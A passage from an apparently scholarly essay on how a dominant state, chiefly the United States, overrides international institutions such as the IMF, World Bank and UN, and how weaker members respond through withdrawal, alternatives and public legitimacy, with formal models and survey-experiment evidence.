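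Aspinwall attributes the difference to domestic politics. Centrist parties tended to favour fixed rates, while parties further to the left or right tended to oppose them, and the French and Italian political systems gave centrists more control over the decision. The British prime minister, James Callaghan, first supported joining but changed his mind to hold his minority government together. Other scholars add that the exchange-rate system let weak-currency governments, Italy's above all, pursue unpopular policies they already wanted and put some of the blame on Europe. This argument is close to the rival reading of Mexico.

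France poses another problem for Gruber's argument because it helped design the system yet accepted the same burden as Italy. Helping to create the new status quo therefore did not protect a state from having to adjust to it. Britain's entry in 1990 seems to support him more, since exclusion may become harder for an outsider to bear over time. But Britain left in 1992, when it could not hold its exchange rate, so membership had not become indispensable.

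In a 2003 working paper with the same title as his chapter, Gruber asks why institutions of this kind leave so much room to change the terms later, as the system's rules did by allowing periodic adjustment. He answers that architects worry about what happens when a reluctant member elects a new government. Flexible rules give the losers some relief and make them less likely to challenge the whole arrangement. On this account, even a state with go-it-alone power makes concessions to keep unwilling members in, although it does so after they have joined and on terms it finds tolerable.

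### Consent under a restricted choice

Moe makes a broader point with the example of a robber who demands "your money or your life". The robber exercises power by taking away the option the victim had before, which was to keep both. An economist could describe handing over the wallet as a voluntary exchange, because the victim prefers losing money to dying, but that description leaves out the option the robber removed.

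Moe calls this agenda control, and Gruber accepts the term as a description of go-it-alone power. Agenda control can also protect a status quo. A powerful state may leave existing arrangements alone and prevent a better alternative from being considered, for instance by discouraging allies from founding a rival organisation. An observer would see no change, but the participation constraint stays loose because the outside option never improves.

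Institutions can thus be structures of both cooperation and power. The states that design an institution cooperate with each other, and their success lets them impose the result on other states. Moe observes that the losers in domestic politics have to live under a new agency's rules unless they leave the country. States can usually leave an organisation more easily than citizens can leave a state, but leaving does little for them if the organisation has already changed conditions outside it.

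This is a problem for treating membership as evidence of mutual gain, as some leading scholars of institutional design do when they assume that states leave institutions that do not benefit them. It also weakens Stone's definition of legitimacy as voluntary participation. In the example above, an organisation that overrode its rules in 70% of periods would still be legitimate by that definition, because its weaker member would choose to stay.

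Moe does not think it matters much whether such a case is called coercion. He wants scholars to measure how much worse off a state is than under the arrangement it lost. He concedes that others may dispute Gruber's cases, because it is hard to calculate what each country would have gained under different circumstances. The measurement also depends on which status quo is used. Europe's floating exchange rates were only a few years old in 1978, and a falling dollar was already straining them. If that arrangement would have changed anyway, comparing 1979 with 1977 exaggerates what Germany and France took away.

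### Threats to act outside the Security Council

In 2001 the political scientist Erik Voeten applied similar reasoning to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. According to Verdier, Voeten concluded that a superpower able to act outside the Council can win agreements there that other members would otherwise veto.

In a hypothetical case, the possible responses to a crisis range from 0, no action, to 10, the full intervention that the dominant state wants. Each state loses one point for every step between the outcome and its ideal. Another permanent member wants 0, which is also the present situation. If the dominant state cannot act alone, the other member vetoes every proposal and the outcome stays at 0.

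Now suppose that the dominant state can intervene alone but loses an extra 4 by doing so. It would end up at −4, which is better than the −10 it gets from no action, so its threat to intervene is credible. It would accept any resolution at 6 or above, and the other member would accept anything below 10. A resolution at 7 leaves the dominant state at −3 and the other member at −7. Both prefer this to intervention without the Council, so the other member lets the resolution pass even though it was better off at 0. In Voeten's model, too, the agreement usually falls short of the superpower's preferred outcome.

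The threat to act alone has to be believable. If acting alone cost 12, the dominant state would rather do nothing, and the veto would hold. But the other member may not know whether the true cost is 4 or 12. If it thinks each is equally likely, it expects to lose 5 on average from a veto, which is less than the 6 it would lose under the mildest resolution the dominant state would accept, so it vetoes. If the true cost is 4, the dominant state then intervenes alone, and both are worse off than with the resolution at 7. Voeten's model allows for such failures, and he used it to help explain why the Council could not agree on intervention in Kosovo.

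A formal veto therefore protects a weaker member only as far as it can stop the action itself. But Voeten is less pessimistic than Gruber about what weaker members get in return. Verdier notes that Voeten, like Stone, expects the superpower to accept defeat on issues that matter less to it.

### Which partners a large state wants

The examples so far assume that the dominant state wants everyone to join. In the model in *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London 2008), it can choose its partners. States of different sizes contribute to a public good in each period. The largest state first names the partners it wants and how much effort it expects from them, knowing that some will refuse if it asks for too much. The partners then decide how much to contribute. Extra effort produces more of the good, but with diminishing returns.

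They find that a very large leading state builds institutions and forms a narrow coalition of states that contribute heavily. A smaller leading state asks for less, gathers a broader coalition and is more inclined to treat all states alike. Participation generally rises as the leading state's strength declines. A state that the leader did not want therefore gains nothing by threatening to stay out. A state inside the narrow coalition is in a better position, because the leader would have to replace its large contribution.

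In the model, excluding a state also burdens the states that cooperate. For some goods, exclusion is prohibitively difficult. The United States could not practically have abandoned Monaco to the Soviet Union for failing to contribute to Western defence, and France did not lose much security when it withdrew from NATO's military cooperation. Trade benefits are easier to withhold, as China found during its long effort to join the WTO, but withholding them is still inconvenient for the insiders. If 20 countries replaced a common trade agreement with separate treaties between each pair, they would have to negotiate 190 treaties.

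A state that joined reluctantly may still acquire an interest in keeping others out, which makes it a poor ally for those still outside. Stone and colleagues point out that Mexico stood to lose its privileged access to the American and Canadian markets if a planned free trade area took in the rest of the Americas.

### What going it alone requires

A dominant state has go-it-alone power only if it can gain by acting alone or with a few willing partners. The United States can do this more easily in trade, where the main benefit other states seek is access to its market, than in crisis lending. If the project cannot succeed without something the weaker members supply, the dominant state needs their agreement to create the new status quo, and they can set conditions before they agree.

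The excluded states must also be unable to combine. Suppose ten states each get −5 alone, and each partner in a rival organisation adds 1 to a member's payoff. If all ten joined the rival, each would get 4, the value of the old status quo, and the limit on overrides would return to 30%. If the dominant state overrides the rules in 60% of periods, membership of its organisation is worth −2, but two states that left together would get only −4 each. A rival is better than staying only if it has at least five members, so every government may want one and still stay because it does not expect four others to leave with it. The dominant state can exploit this by treating six of the ten well. The remaining four would then get at most −2 each by leaving together, the same as they get by staying.

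International relations scholars call it balancing when weaker states join forces against a stronger one. In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, a 2001 review of Gruber's book, Rosecrance praises the book's insight into why states join institutions even when balance-of-power considerations suggest they should not. But he disagrees with Gruber about why balancing has declined and why institutions have grown stronger and more numerous. The disagreement matters because exclusion does less harm to states that can find other partners. European states eventually built alternatives to Intelsat, a satellite consortium that began under American control, and states shut out of an American AGI project would have to consider whether they could do the same.

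The value of being outside can also change after a state joins. It falls further if firms and investors settle inside the new organisation, and rises if a rival appears or the organisation performs badly. A dominant state that overrides shared institutions nearly as much as members will tolerate today has no margin if their alternatives improve.

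## What lending and withdrawal records show

Under Stone's bargain, weaker members tolerate overrides because they are rare. If that is right, signs of American influence in lending records should appear in a few important cases and be hard to find elsewhere. If a dominant state intervened all the time, some members should eventually leave. Researchers have to infer influence from loan terms, votes, speeches and departures, because neither loan records nor lists of withdrawals record overrides directly.

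### Easier terms for vulnerable friends

When the IMF lends, the borrower promises policy changes, called conditions, such as a smaller budget deficit or the sale of a state firm. For his 2008 study, Stone used IMF records on the 96 countries that had IMF programmes between 1992 and 2002. He sorted the conditions into 19 categories and counted how many categories the IMF was checking at each test date. The monthly average was six. The count measures how many areas of policy a loan's conditions covered, but not how strict each condition was.

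Stone expected American influence to reduce this number, because Washington would intervene as a favour to a client. The United States normally wants borrowers to reform, so it would intervene only for countries it valued for other reasons. In Argentina in 2001, for example, the State Department and the National Security Council pushed for lending while the Treasury was at first reluctant. The borrower also has to ask for help, and a government may prefer to save its influence in Washington until it badly needs a loan.

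The study's first stage estimates who gets a programme, the first of two stages in all. A programme begins only if a government applies and the Fund agrees, and when none begins, a researcher cannot see which side refused. Stone separated the two decisions by assuming that some factors affect only one of them, such as an approaching election for the government's decision and US aid for the Fund's. On that assumption, recipients of US aid were 39% more likely to win approval, while aid from other rich countries made no discernible difference. But if aid recipients applied more readily because they expected gentle treatment, this method would mistake their willingness to apply for the Fund's willingness to approve.

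The second stage explains the number of categories. Stone used the probabilities from the first stage to measure how much each side wanted a deal, then added US aid and three signs that a borrower was financially vulnerable. For a borrower with average administrative capacity, his published coefficients imply that one more unit of US aid changes the expected number of categories by roughly

(2.0 − 0.014T − 0.027D − 0.043S) tenths of one per cent,

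where T is trade as a percentage of GDP, D is debt service as a percentage of exports, and S is the percentage of foreign debt that falls due within a year. The average borrower had a T of about 67, a D of 18 and an S of 10. At those values the terms almost cancel, leaving 0.1, so aid makes almost no difference. If all three are twice as high, the result is −1.7, and aid buys a shorter list of conditions.

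For a highly vulnerable state with a capable administration, an increase of one standard deviation in US aid (a typical gap between borrowers) cut the number of categories of conditions by a third, which would take an average loan from six categories to four. For states with weak administrations and low vulnerability, the same increase in aid raised the number by about 20%, although the sample contained few such cases. Stone suggests that when Washington does not intervene, the Fund's management may take the chance to impose a fuller set of conditions on a well-connected borrower.

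Among countries that received no US aid, none of the three signs of vulnerability affected the conditions. The Fund therefore does not seem to have exploited desperate borrowers, although some of its critics believed it did. Domestic politics, as well as American help, got borrowers easier terms. For example, each additional party in a governing coalition was associated with about 2% fewer categories of conditions.

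Stone argues that other explanations are less plausible because the easier terms for aid recipients depend on how financially vulnerable they are. Better government might explain the easier terms, but it would have to matter only when a country was in financial danger. His argument does not rule out that IMF staff shorten the list of conditions themselves because they expect Washington to protect a friend in a crisis. The same pattern would then appear without Washington intervening. The count of conditions also leaves out anything a borrower had to do before the Executive Board approved the loan, so a friend with a short list may have met its hardest demands in advance.

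### A challenge to the accepted finding

By the 2010s, most scholars of the IMF accepted that it treats friends of the United States better. Copelovitch and Powers (2021), in *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics*, argue that the evidence depends heavily on one measure of friendship, how similarly a country and the United States vote in the UN General Assembly. Assembly resolutions are not binding, and their topics change from year to year. A country can also agree with Washington on many of them without being important to it.

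They therefore added measures based on commitments that require a government to give something up, namely the treaties it has joined and the international organisations it belongs to. They then looked at how IMF lending to up to 159 countries changed between 1974 and 2014 as each country moved politically closer to the United States or further away. The table gives the estimated effect of moving one standard deviation further away.

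| Measure of distance from the United States | Chance of a new programme in a given year | Size of the loan | Conditions (weighted count) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN voting | 3.4 percentage points lower | no clear effect | 9.8 more |
| Treaties joined | 5.7 percentage points higher | about 60% larger | 10.4 more |
| Organisations joined | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Organisations with power to enforce decisions | no clear effect | no clear effect | 25.8 more |

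If favouritism shapes lending, distant countries should be less likely to get a programme, and their loans should be smaller and carry more conditions. The first two columns of results give little support for this, because the only result that fits is statistically weak and both treaty results are the opposite of what favouritism predicts. The results on conditions fit much better, with distant countries facing more conditions on three of the four measures.

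Copelovitch and Powers also doubt that the influence belongs to the United States alone. They repeated the tests using each borrower's distance from the average position of the five traditionally largest shareholders (the United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain). Distance from this average predicted outcomes about as well as distance from the United States did. The five countries vote so similarly at the UN that a borrower close to one is usually close to the others. When they disagree, the United States can fail to get what it wants. In 1989 Mexico asked for a 40% increase in its IMF loan with strong American support, but Britain and Germany objected and the Fund postponed the increase.

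If the United States could direct the IMF alone, its friends should get favorable treatment even when the other four large shareholders are less close to them. Copelovitch and Powers found no such pattern in most versions of this test. In one version, greater distance from Washington was associated with smaller loans when the United States was further from the borrower than the other four were. That would suggest a power to reduce loans to countries Washington dislikes rather than to reward its friends.

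The challenge weakens Stone's 2008 result less than it weakens the wider literature. Stone found that UN voting had no discernible effect on conditions. His result depends on US aid, which Copelovitch and Powers do not test. He also claims that influence operates only for certain borrowers in trouble, while they estimate average effects, which can hide a strong effect in a few cases. Their method compares each country with itself in other years, so an ally that stayed equally close to Washington throughout contributes little to the estimates.

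Their results also partly support selective influence. In most of their models, countries holding a temporary seat on the UN Security Council had about nine fewer weighted conditions, although they were no more likely to get a programme and their loans were no larger. A seat makes a country's vote valuable for only two years, which fits the short-lived interests Stone describes. But the other large shareholders also care about Security Council votes, so this does not show that Washington acted alone.

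The two accounts disagree most about the effect of the American outside option. Stone treats it as a source of leverage, because other members want to keep the United States engaged. Copelovitch and Powers think it often weakens the United States inside the Fund. Other members know the United States can offer a troubled country a bilateral rescue or a central bank currency swap, and they want it to use its own resources before theirs.

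### What directors do in the boardroom

Voting records show little about who wanted what at the IMF because formal votes are rare. In 1998 the US executive director, Karen Lissakers, told Congress that the Board had held only 12 formal votes in its last 2,000 funding decisions, according to CEPR's *The IMF's Lost Influence in the 21st Century and Its Implications*. Transcripts of the Board's discussions contain much more information.

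Forster, Honig and Kentikelenis (2025), in *Formal governance matters*, collected every comment that Board members made in 3,111 discussions of developing countries between 1995 and 2015. They found that comments by the same five large shareholders were related to those shareholders' own trade and aid interests, and the five often referred to one another. When the five expressed a preference for freer markets in a country, that country's later loans tended to contain more conditions promoting freer markets.

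*Board games*, a conference paper by Forster, Kentikelenis and Seabrooke on the same discussions, counts a state as leading a discussion if its representative was among the first five speakers and also among those who spoke longest. The United States spoke in 92% of the meetings and led 16% of them, while Germany, France, Britain and Japan each led between 3% and 6%. Leading took preparation, and a former director recalled booking a place in the speaking order and arranging for an ally to speak first.

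Forster and colleagues found that programmes contained more conditions when the United States led a discussion or worked through allies, even after accounting for the borrower's economic situation and importance to Washington. Stone found that American influence reduced the number of conditions. Both findings could be right if they describe different kinds of influence. In ordinary cases, American directors argue openly for market reforms, which the other large shareholders also want, and the Fund asks for more conditions. When an important friendly country is in trouble, American officials quietly ask for fewer. Only the quiet requests would be an override, since a director who speaks at a Board meeting is using the normal channel.

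The link between speeches and conditions may have another cause. Directors probably speak longer about countries whose problems worry them, and those countries may need broader programmes regardless of what directors say. Statistical controls reduce this problem, but they cannot account for everything a director knew about a country.

### Votes that the United States lost

In the late 1970s and the mid-1990s, the boards of the development banks approved nearly every loan that the United States opposed.

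The defeats partly fit Stone's bargain, because the dominant state lost under the formal rules on decisions that mattered less to it and stayed in the organisation. It also opposed only about 5% of the loans considered in the earlier period. But Washington may have cared so little about these loans that accepting defeat required no restraint.

The losses also involve a different use of power from the one Stone measured. In the development banks, the United States was trying to stop loans to other countries, whereas in his IMF data it appears to have been getting better terms for countries it liked. Helping a friend may be easier, because other members have less reason to resist a favour that does them little harm than an attempt to block a loan that many of them want. Nobody keeps a complete record of blocking, which would also have to include projects that staff never proposed because they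 expected American opposition.

### Restraint or rare need

If Stone is right that American influence over loan terms was selective, the United States may have held back because it feared losing other members' participation or support, or it may seldom have wanted more influence.

The frequency of overrides alone doesn't show how much an institution constrains a dominant state. In the worked example from the formal models, the state overrides in 20% of periods when the override cost is 8. It would override equally often at a cost of 2 if its gain exceeded 2 in only one period out of five. The higher cost deters many overrides that the state would have liked, whereas at the lower cost the state is almost free to override but has little reason to.

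Stone himself offers a third possible explanation, that borrowers with good access to markets want to save their influence and so do not ask Washington for help. If he is right, part of the selectivity comes from the borrowers' choices and is weak evidence of how much the dominant state fears the reaction of other members.

Favourable treatment may also increase the need for rescues. Malis and colleagues cite work by Phillip Lipscy and Haillie Na-Kyung Lee, who found that allies of the United States and other powerful states hold smaller currency reserves and suffer more currency and banking crises. A government that expects a rescue on easy terms has less reason to guard against a crisis. If so, overrides that are rare at first can lead to more of the crises that prompt them.

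To identify restraint, a researcher would need cases in which Washington badly wanted an exception but decided not to ask for one. A researcher could also test whether overrides became less common when other members gained better alternatives while American interests stayed the same. The nearest evidence is that the United States led more than two-fifths of Board discussions in 1995 and fewer than one-tenth in 2015. Forster and colleagues connect this change with declining American power, which would fit Stone's prediction of greater restraint. But they also mention lower demand for IMF loans after 2000 and calls for transparency, which may have moved influence out of the boardroom, so the United States may be speaking less in recorded meetings but intervening just as often by telephone.

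### Who withdraws

Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas have compiled the most systematic records of withdrawal. In *Hello, goodbye* (2019), they identified about 200 withdrawals from 493 intergovernmental organisations since 1945, or roughly three a year across all of them. They found that geopolitical factors had driven past withdrawals more than nationalism, which many commentators had blamed for departures such as Britain's from the European Union. These factors included diverging preferences between states and contagion, meaning that one departure makes others more likely.

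When one member leaves, others may follow, so the dominant state has more reason to keep even minor members content. This contagion also helps dissatisfied states coordinate, since each can see that it would not be leaving alone.

Diverging preferences are a less direct test of the bargain. A member may disagree with an organisation because a dominant state keeps overriding the rules, or because the member's own government or alliances have changed. Without a record of overrides to compare with withdrawals, a researcher cannot tell how many withdrawals were responses to the dominant state's conduct.

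Some departures happen because the dominant state has too little influence over an organisation, rather than too much. In the model by Malis and colleagues, the dominant state itself leaves in this situation, and the United States has left several UN bodies. A rise in total withdrawals could therefore mean that the participation constraint has failed for either the dominant state or weaker members.

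In their 2025 book, *Exit from International Organizations*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas extend the study to 198 states and 534 organisations over more than a century. They argue that states use exit to negotiate changes in an institution, and that leaving damages a state's reputation and its cooperation with others. The prospect of these losses lets the dominant state override the institution more often before a weaker member leaves. In the worked example, a loss of 2 per period from leaving would raise the share of overrides that the weaker member accepts from 30% to 40%.

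Even a perfect list of withdrawals would be hard to interpret. A dominant state that knows exactly how much its partners will tolerate can stop just short of that point, and then nobody leaves, whether they would tolerate a little or a lot. Withdrawals happen mainly when someone misjudges the limit or circumstances change suddenly, so their rarity is weak evidence about whether members are satisfied or trapped.

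### Concessions where members have alternatives

Lipscy avoids part of this problem by looking at concessions instead of departures. In *Explaining Institutional Change* (2015), he compares the IMF with the World Bank. Both began in 1944, and they have almost the same members and distribute votes in similar ways. But the World Bank has many more competitors. A country that wants money for a road can go to a regional development bank or a foreign government's aid agency, and a rich country can set up an agency of its own. Rescuing a country from a currency crisis takes a very large pool of money at short notice, which few lenders besides the IMF can provide.

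Members have more alternatives to the World Bank than to the IMF, so if outside options give them bargaining power, a country whose economy is growing quickly should gain votes sooner at the Bank. Lipscy found that voting shares at the Bank did adjust more readily to changes in members' economic weight. This is some of the best evidence that alternatives produce concessions, because the two institutions are otherwise very similar and the effect doesn't require any member to leave.

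The comparison still covers only two organisations, which may differ in ways unrelated to competition. For example, IMF quotas also help determine how much a member can borrow, so changing them has more consequences for everyone. The concessions consist of formal votes, and a rising state that gains a larger share may be no safer from an override on an issue that Washington cares about intensely. The members that benefit most are those rich enough to lend elsewhere, while a poor borrower gains mainly if other lenders want its business.

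### Losses that withdrawal records miss

A list of withdrawals covers only members, so it leaves out states that never joined. Britain would not have appeared on such a list while it stayed out of the European exchange-rate mechanism, even though the mechanism had failed to win its participation. The list would also omit a government that declines to sign a treaty because it expects the dominant state to ignore the terms. These omissions make the participation constraint look looser than it is, because the states with the strongest objections are missing.

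Members can also stay in an institution but stop using it. A government can avoid borrowing from the IMF by building up reserves of foreign currency. Stone's first stage captures some of this, because it includes countries that could have applied for a programme but did not. He estimated that a country with reserves one standard deviation above the average was 54% less likely to apply. Such a country keeps its membership and votes, but the Fund and its dominant shareholder have lost most of their influence over its policies.

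A better measure of exit would therefore be the share of a member's crisis lending, trade disputes or development projects that goes through the organisation each year. It would need careful interpretation, because a country may stop borrowing from the IMF simply because its economy is doing well. A fall in borrowing would be better evidence of discontent if the same governments were also paying to build reserves or arranging credit with one another.

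## Survey experiments on dominance and public support

Survey experiments directly measure whether people believe in an organisation's right to decide, which records of loans and departures do not show. Researchers randomly divide people into groups, give each group a slightly different description of the same organisation and ask everyone the same questions. Because the groups are random, a clear difference between their average answers is probably an effect of the description.

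### Publics outside the dominant state

Tana Johnson's *Guilt by association* (2011) is an early work on how influential states affect an organisation's legitimacy. Dellmuth and Tallberg's *Public opinion and international organizations* (2025) summarises her finding that organisations whose procedures give major powers a special say lose public support in other countries. People may object to unequal power itself, or only to the particular state that has it. If they object only to the state, a popular state would risk little public support by dominating an organisation.

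Arias and Hulvey (2024), in *China's Leadership of IOs*, ran an experiment that helps separate these explanations. They surveyed 533 people in Brazil and 537 in France. Each person read a short article about the election of a new head of a UN organisation, who was Swiss, Chinese or American depending on the group. Participants then answered questions about the UN's legitimacy, and the researchers combined the answers into an index.

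The UN's legitimacy was about nine percentage points lower with a Chinese head than with a Swiss one, and about five points lower with an American head, although the American effect was not statistically significant in Brazil alone. Arias and Hulvey had expected an American head to make little difference, because people already know what the United States wants. The result suggests people object to control by any great power, and the larger Chinese effect suggests they also care which one it is.

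The difference between the two countries is harder to interpret. A Chinese head lowered the UN's legitimacy by about ten points in France and seven in Brazil. Dislike of China could explain this difference, since French respondents saw China as more of a threat than Brazilians did (3.25 versus 2.22 on a five-point scale). But the French also think better of the UN to begin with, so their opinion had further to fall. With fewer than 200 people per group in each country, a three-point gap could also be due to chance.

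The UN's loss did not harm China. When a Chinese national led the UN, French respondents' trust in China was about six points higher, and Brazilians were about seven points more likely to prefer China to the United States as the world's most powerful country. An American head had no significant effect on the reputation of the United States. A dominant state may therefore not be harmed immediately when an organisation loses legitimacy. The harm comes later, if the state needs the organisation's approval and that approval persuades fewer people.

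Organisations do have some legitimacy to lose. Dellmuth and Tallberg describe an experiment by Bulman and colleagues in nine middle-income countries, where people tended to view loans from the IMF, the World Bank and private lenders more favourably than loans from the United States, and liked Chinese loans least. Bulman and colleagues argue that people dislike foreign debt more when they think it infringes on their country's sovereignty. The United States is the IMF's largest shareholder, yet people in borrowing countries seem to distinguish the Fund from the US government. They could stop doing so if they saw the United States override the Fund.

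Good results might make up for unfair procedures. In an earlier experiment, Dellmuth, Tallberg and Jan Aart Scholte gave people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States information about the procedures or performance of organisations that included the IMF and the UN Security Council. Both kinds of information changed people's beliefs about the organisations' legitimacy. This suggests that an organisation could keep much of its support if it ends crises quickly, even if it lets a dominant state interfere.

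In two experiments on the global role of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, Allen and Sahasrabuddhe found that information about procedures affected people's trust in the institution but not their support for its policies, while information about performance affected their support but not their trust. If the same is true of international organisations, good results would not restore the trust that an override destroyed. But losing that trust might do little immediate harm, since people would still support the organisation's policies.

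### The dominant state's own public

Americans may welcome the same influence that people elsewhere resent. For *At What Cost?* (2021), Brutger and Clark surveyed about 1,875 American adults in July 2020. Respondents read a description of American participation in either the World Bank or the UN, and some also read about how much the United States pays, how much influence it has, or both. The main question was whether the United States should contribute more or less money.

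Information about American influence made conservatives more willing to fund the organisations and liberals less willing. Further analysis suggested that liberals thought such influence unfair. Information about the cost sharply reduced support for funding, but the researchers were surprised that it did so mainly among liberals. In a second experiment, run for the published version, conservatives supported more funding to secure American influence and might even accept higher taxes for it. Liberals who learned that funding bought influence preferred to reduce it.

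The liberals in the first experiment began with a higher opinion of the two organisations, rating their legitimacy at 3.91 out of 5 on average, against 3.23 among conservatives. Evidence of American dominance therefore puts off the people who otherwise like international organisations most, and wins over some of those who like them least. A president's voter base largely determines which reaction matters more to him.

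A president whose supporters like seeing the country get its way has a reason to override openly. In the worked example from the formal models, the dominant state overrides in 20% of periods if each override carries a penalty of 8. A domestic political reward worth 1 would lower the net penalty to 7 and raise the share to 30%, which is the most the weaker member will accept. Any larger reward would make the weaker member leave. The bad publicity that Stone expects to deter overrides works only if the override is unpopular at home or the government cares about its reputation abroad.

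Brutger and Clark's respondents read about formal influence, including vetoes, so the experiment does not show how Americans would react if their government broke the rules. Some conservatives who favor a veto might still object to rule-breaking.

People in a weaker member state might also support an institution more when their own government has influence in it, including the extra formal power it gets under Stone's bargain. But Dellmuth and Tallberg describe the evidence on this effect as complex, so more votes may compensate a finance ministry without doing much to reassure the country's voters.

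### Who tells people about an override

In *Elite communication and the popular legitimacy of international organizations*, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2020) tested how praise and criticism of five international organisations affected the views of almost 10,000 people in three countries. Statements by governments and civil society groups moved opinion more than statements by the organisations themselves. In a 2025 review, they conclude that criticism usually has more effect than praise, although hearing both can reduce the effect of either.

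A complaint by a member government should therefore do more damage than the organisation's staff can repair, but governments do not always complain. Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues found that member states defended the IMF in public more often than they blamed it, even though blaming it might have helped them avoid responsibility for unpopular policies. They argue that this is because blame harms cooperation. A government that has just been overruled under American pressure may not tell its voters because it wants another loan.

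*Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States* (Chaudoin and Lim, 2025) reports large survey experiments in four countries, including India and South Africa, on accusations that a country had broken international law. The accusations could persuade people or provoke a backlash, depending on what people already believed and how much they trusted the source.

Both reactions can be reasonable, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance that a state has broken a rule. If she expects the accuser to accuse 80% of guilty states and 20% of innocent ones, an accusation raises her estimate to 80%. But if she thinks the accuser mostly smears its rivals, accusing 40% of guilty states and 60% of innocent ones, the same accusation lowers her estimate to 40%. In the same way, people who distrust China may think better of the United States after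 China accuses it of manipulating an organisation.

Opinion can also spread between ordinary people. In experiments in Brazil, Germany and the United States, Ecker-Ehrhardt and colleagues told people what other citizens thought of an organisation. Respondents moved towards the majority view, especially when it was negative and united. An experiment that measures only each person's reaction to a single text doesn't capture this influence, so it could understate the damage from a widely discussed scandal.

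However, Americans' opinions of international organisations tend to be stable. Koru and Mutz interviewed the same Americans in five rounds and found no overall decline in support for four organisations, although Democrats' and Republicans' views diverged. Respondents also rarely distinguished between the organisations. In a related experiment, Republicans judged even fictitious organisations to be more liberal if the description called them international. People who view international organisations this generally may hardly react to an override at one of them, or may think less of them all.

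### Breaking a norm or remaking it

The political scientist Ian Hurd argues that when a powerful state openly breaks a rule, it can damage the rule or remake it. The state usually gives a reason, which often amounts to a proposal for a different rule. The effect on legitimacy depends on how other states respond. If they reject the reason, the state looks like a violator, and belief in both the rule and the state's leadership may suffer. If they accept the reason and later use it themselves, the conduct becomes normal.

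Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials argued for a wider right to use force against threats that were not yet imminent. Many governments rejected that argument, so the invasion is widely seen as a breach of the existing rule on the use of force. If most governments had adopted the argument, the invasion might now be seen as the first use of a new rule.

A dominant state cannot change a rule in this way by overriding it secretly, because others have no chance to accept its justification. A state that wants lasting freedom of action may therefore prefer to act openly and face criticism. Weaker members have reason to object even when they cannot stop an override, since their silence may later count as acceptance.

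Survey experiments measure people's first reactions, minutes after they learn of a great power's influence. They cannot show whether those people would still object ten years later, after other states had begun to behave the same way.

### From public opinion to government action

Governments decide whether to leave, fund or obey an international organisation, so a fall in public support restrains a dominant state only if governments respond to it. Sceptics doubt that they do, arguing that citizens take little interest in these organisations and have few ways to hold them to account, and that state interests and power determine what the organisations do.

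Sometimes the public acts directly, as when British voters chose to leave the European Union in a referendum and protesters disrupted the WTO's 1999 meeting in Seattle. More often, public opinion affects outcomes only by influencing governments. In 2016, the European Union and the United States shelved talks on a transatlantic trade agreement after intense popular opposition in Europe.

Some systematic evidence supports this indirect effect. Schneider found that governments in EU negotiations take positions that serve politically important voters and defend those positions throughout the talks. In an experiment by Sommerer and Tallberg, national politicians took public opinion into account when deciding how much authority and money international organisations should have. Dellmuth and Tallberg summarise both results, which concern the kinds of decision a weaker member could use to withhold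 support without leaving.

Politicians may also react to dominance much as voters do. Brutger and Clark cite Kertzer's comparison of 162 pairs of experiments, in which elites and the public responded in the same direction in 98.1% of cases. Their reactions may still have differed in strength. A finance minister who needs a loan may also sign the agreement despite resenting American influence as much as any voter does.

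The evidence becomes mixed at the last step, which is whether political pressure affects the organisation itself. Sommerer and colleagues studied challenges by states and social groups to a broad range of organisations. In some of their analyses, more contestation was associated with weaker powers or fewer resources for the organisation, while in others the association ran the other way or depended on circumstances. Challenges may fail to weaken an organisation if it reforms in response or its supporters rally to it.

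Each link has some support, but the evidence for each comes from different people and organisations. Schneider studied governments negotiating inside the European Union, which has no single dominant member, while Arias and Hulvey asked respondents about the UN. None of these results shows a government leaving an organisation because its public had turned against the organisation over a dominant state's override. Reduced funding, weaker compliance and reluctance to grant new powers are more plausible effects than withdrawal.

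### Visibility and frequency

How often overrides happen determines what membership is worth to a state, and therefore affects the participation constraint. Legitimacy depends on how many people notice the overrides, because people cannot react to something they have not heard about.

People can also react to dominance that has little effect. Arias and Hulvey also examined 12,481 projects of 11 UN agencies between 1988 and 2022 and found that Chinese leadership did little to direct projects towards China's partners or away from its rivals. When they asked 200 people who had worked for international organisations to choose between hypothetical projects, the nationality of the organisation's head made no significant difference. Yet in the public surveys, simply having a Chinese head lowered the UN's legitimacy. This suggests that an organisation can lose legitimacy because it looks captured,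 and may lose none if a dominant state controls it out of public view.

The measured effects are probably larger than those of an ordinary news story. Arias and Hulvey printed the key information in bold, underlined and italic type, asked people to summarise the article and kept only respondents who passed an attention check. Outside an experiment, many people would never see this information. A 2005 Gallup poll found that only 58% of Americans had heard of the World Bank. If a visible sign of American dominance lowers perceived legitimacy by five points among those who notice it, and one person in five does, the public average falls by one point.

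Secrecy can considerably weaken the restraint on a dominant state. Suppose that, in the worked example, the state loses 10 if the public notices an override and nothing otherwise. With a 90% chance of discovery, the expected loss is 9, and the state overrides in 10% of periods. If the chance of discovery falls to 50%, the expected loss is 5, and the state overrides in 50% of periods. The average value of membership to the weaker member then drops to 0, below its outside option of 4.

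More disclosure should in principle reverse this, but officials may adapt to it. Park and Kim find that national newspapers covered the WTO more when it began releasing more of its documents in 2002, and that this coverage affected how WTO staff reported divisions between members. If staff describe disagreements more cautiously when journalists are reading, the public sees more documents but may not learn much more about which members got their way.

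The experiments provide less evidence about the effect of repeated overrides, because respondents typically read one description and answer questions immediately. A tenth override might do more harm than the first, by convincing people that the rules mean nothing, or less, because people have come to expect it. To find out, researchers would have to tell different groups about different numbers of overrides and hold the publicity for each override constant.

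A government that loses out to an override may know about it even when the public does not. A minister whose loan request fails after a call from Washington may know why, and her government can then start building up reserves or looking for another lender while its voters still trust the organisation.

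## Trade and finance cases in which members built alternatives

Governments may take years to respond to a dominant state's conduct, whereas survey respondents react within minutes. In three cases from finance and trade, the United States did something that other members could see and disliked, and some of them built an alternative. These alternatives range from a crisis fund that nobody has drawn on to an appeal system that covers most of world trade.

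### The Asian crisis and the Chiang Mai fund

In July 1997 Thailand ran out of dollars to defend its currency, and the crisis soon spread to Indonesia, South Korea and other Asian countries. The United States had helped pay for the IMF's rescue of Mexico two years earlier, but it added no money of its own to the Fund's loan for Thailand. According to the newspaper columnist Moss, this bitterly disappointed America's Asian allies. Japan led the $17.2 billion rescue of Thailand.

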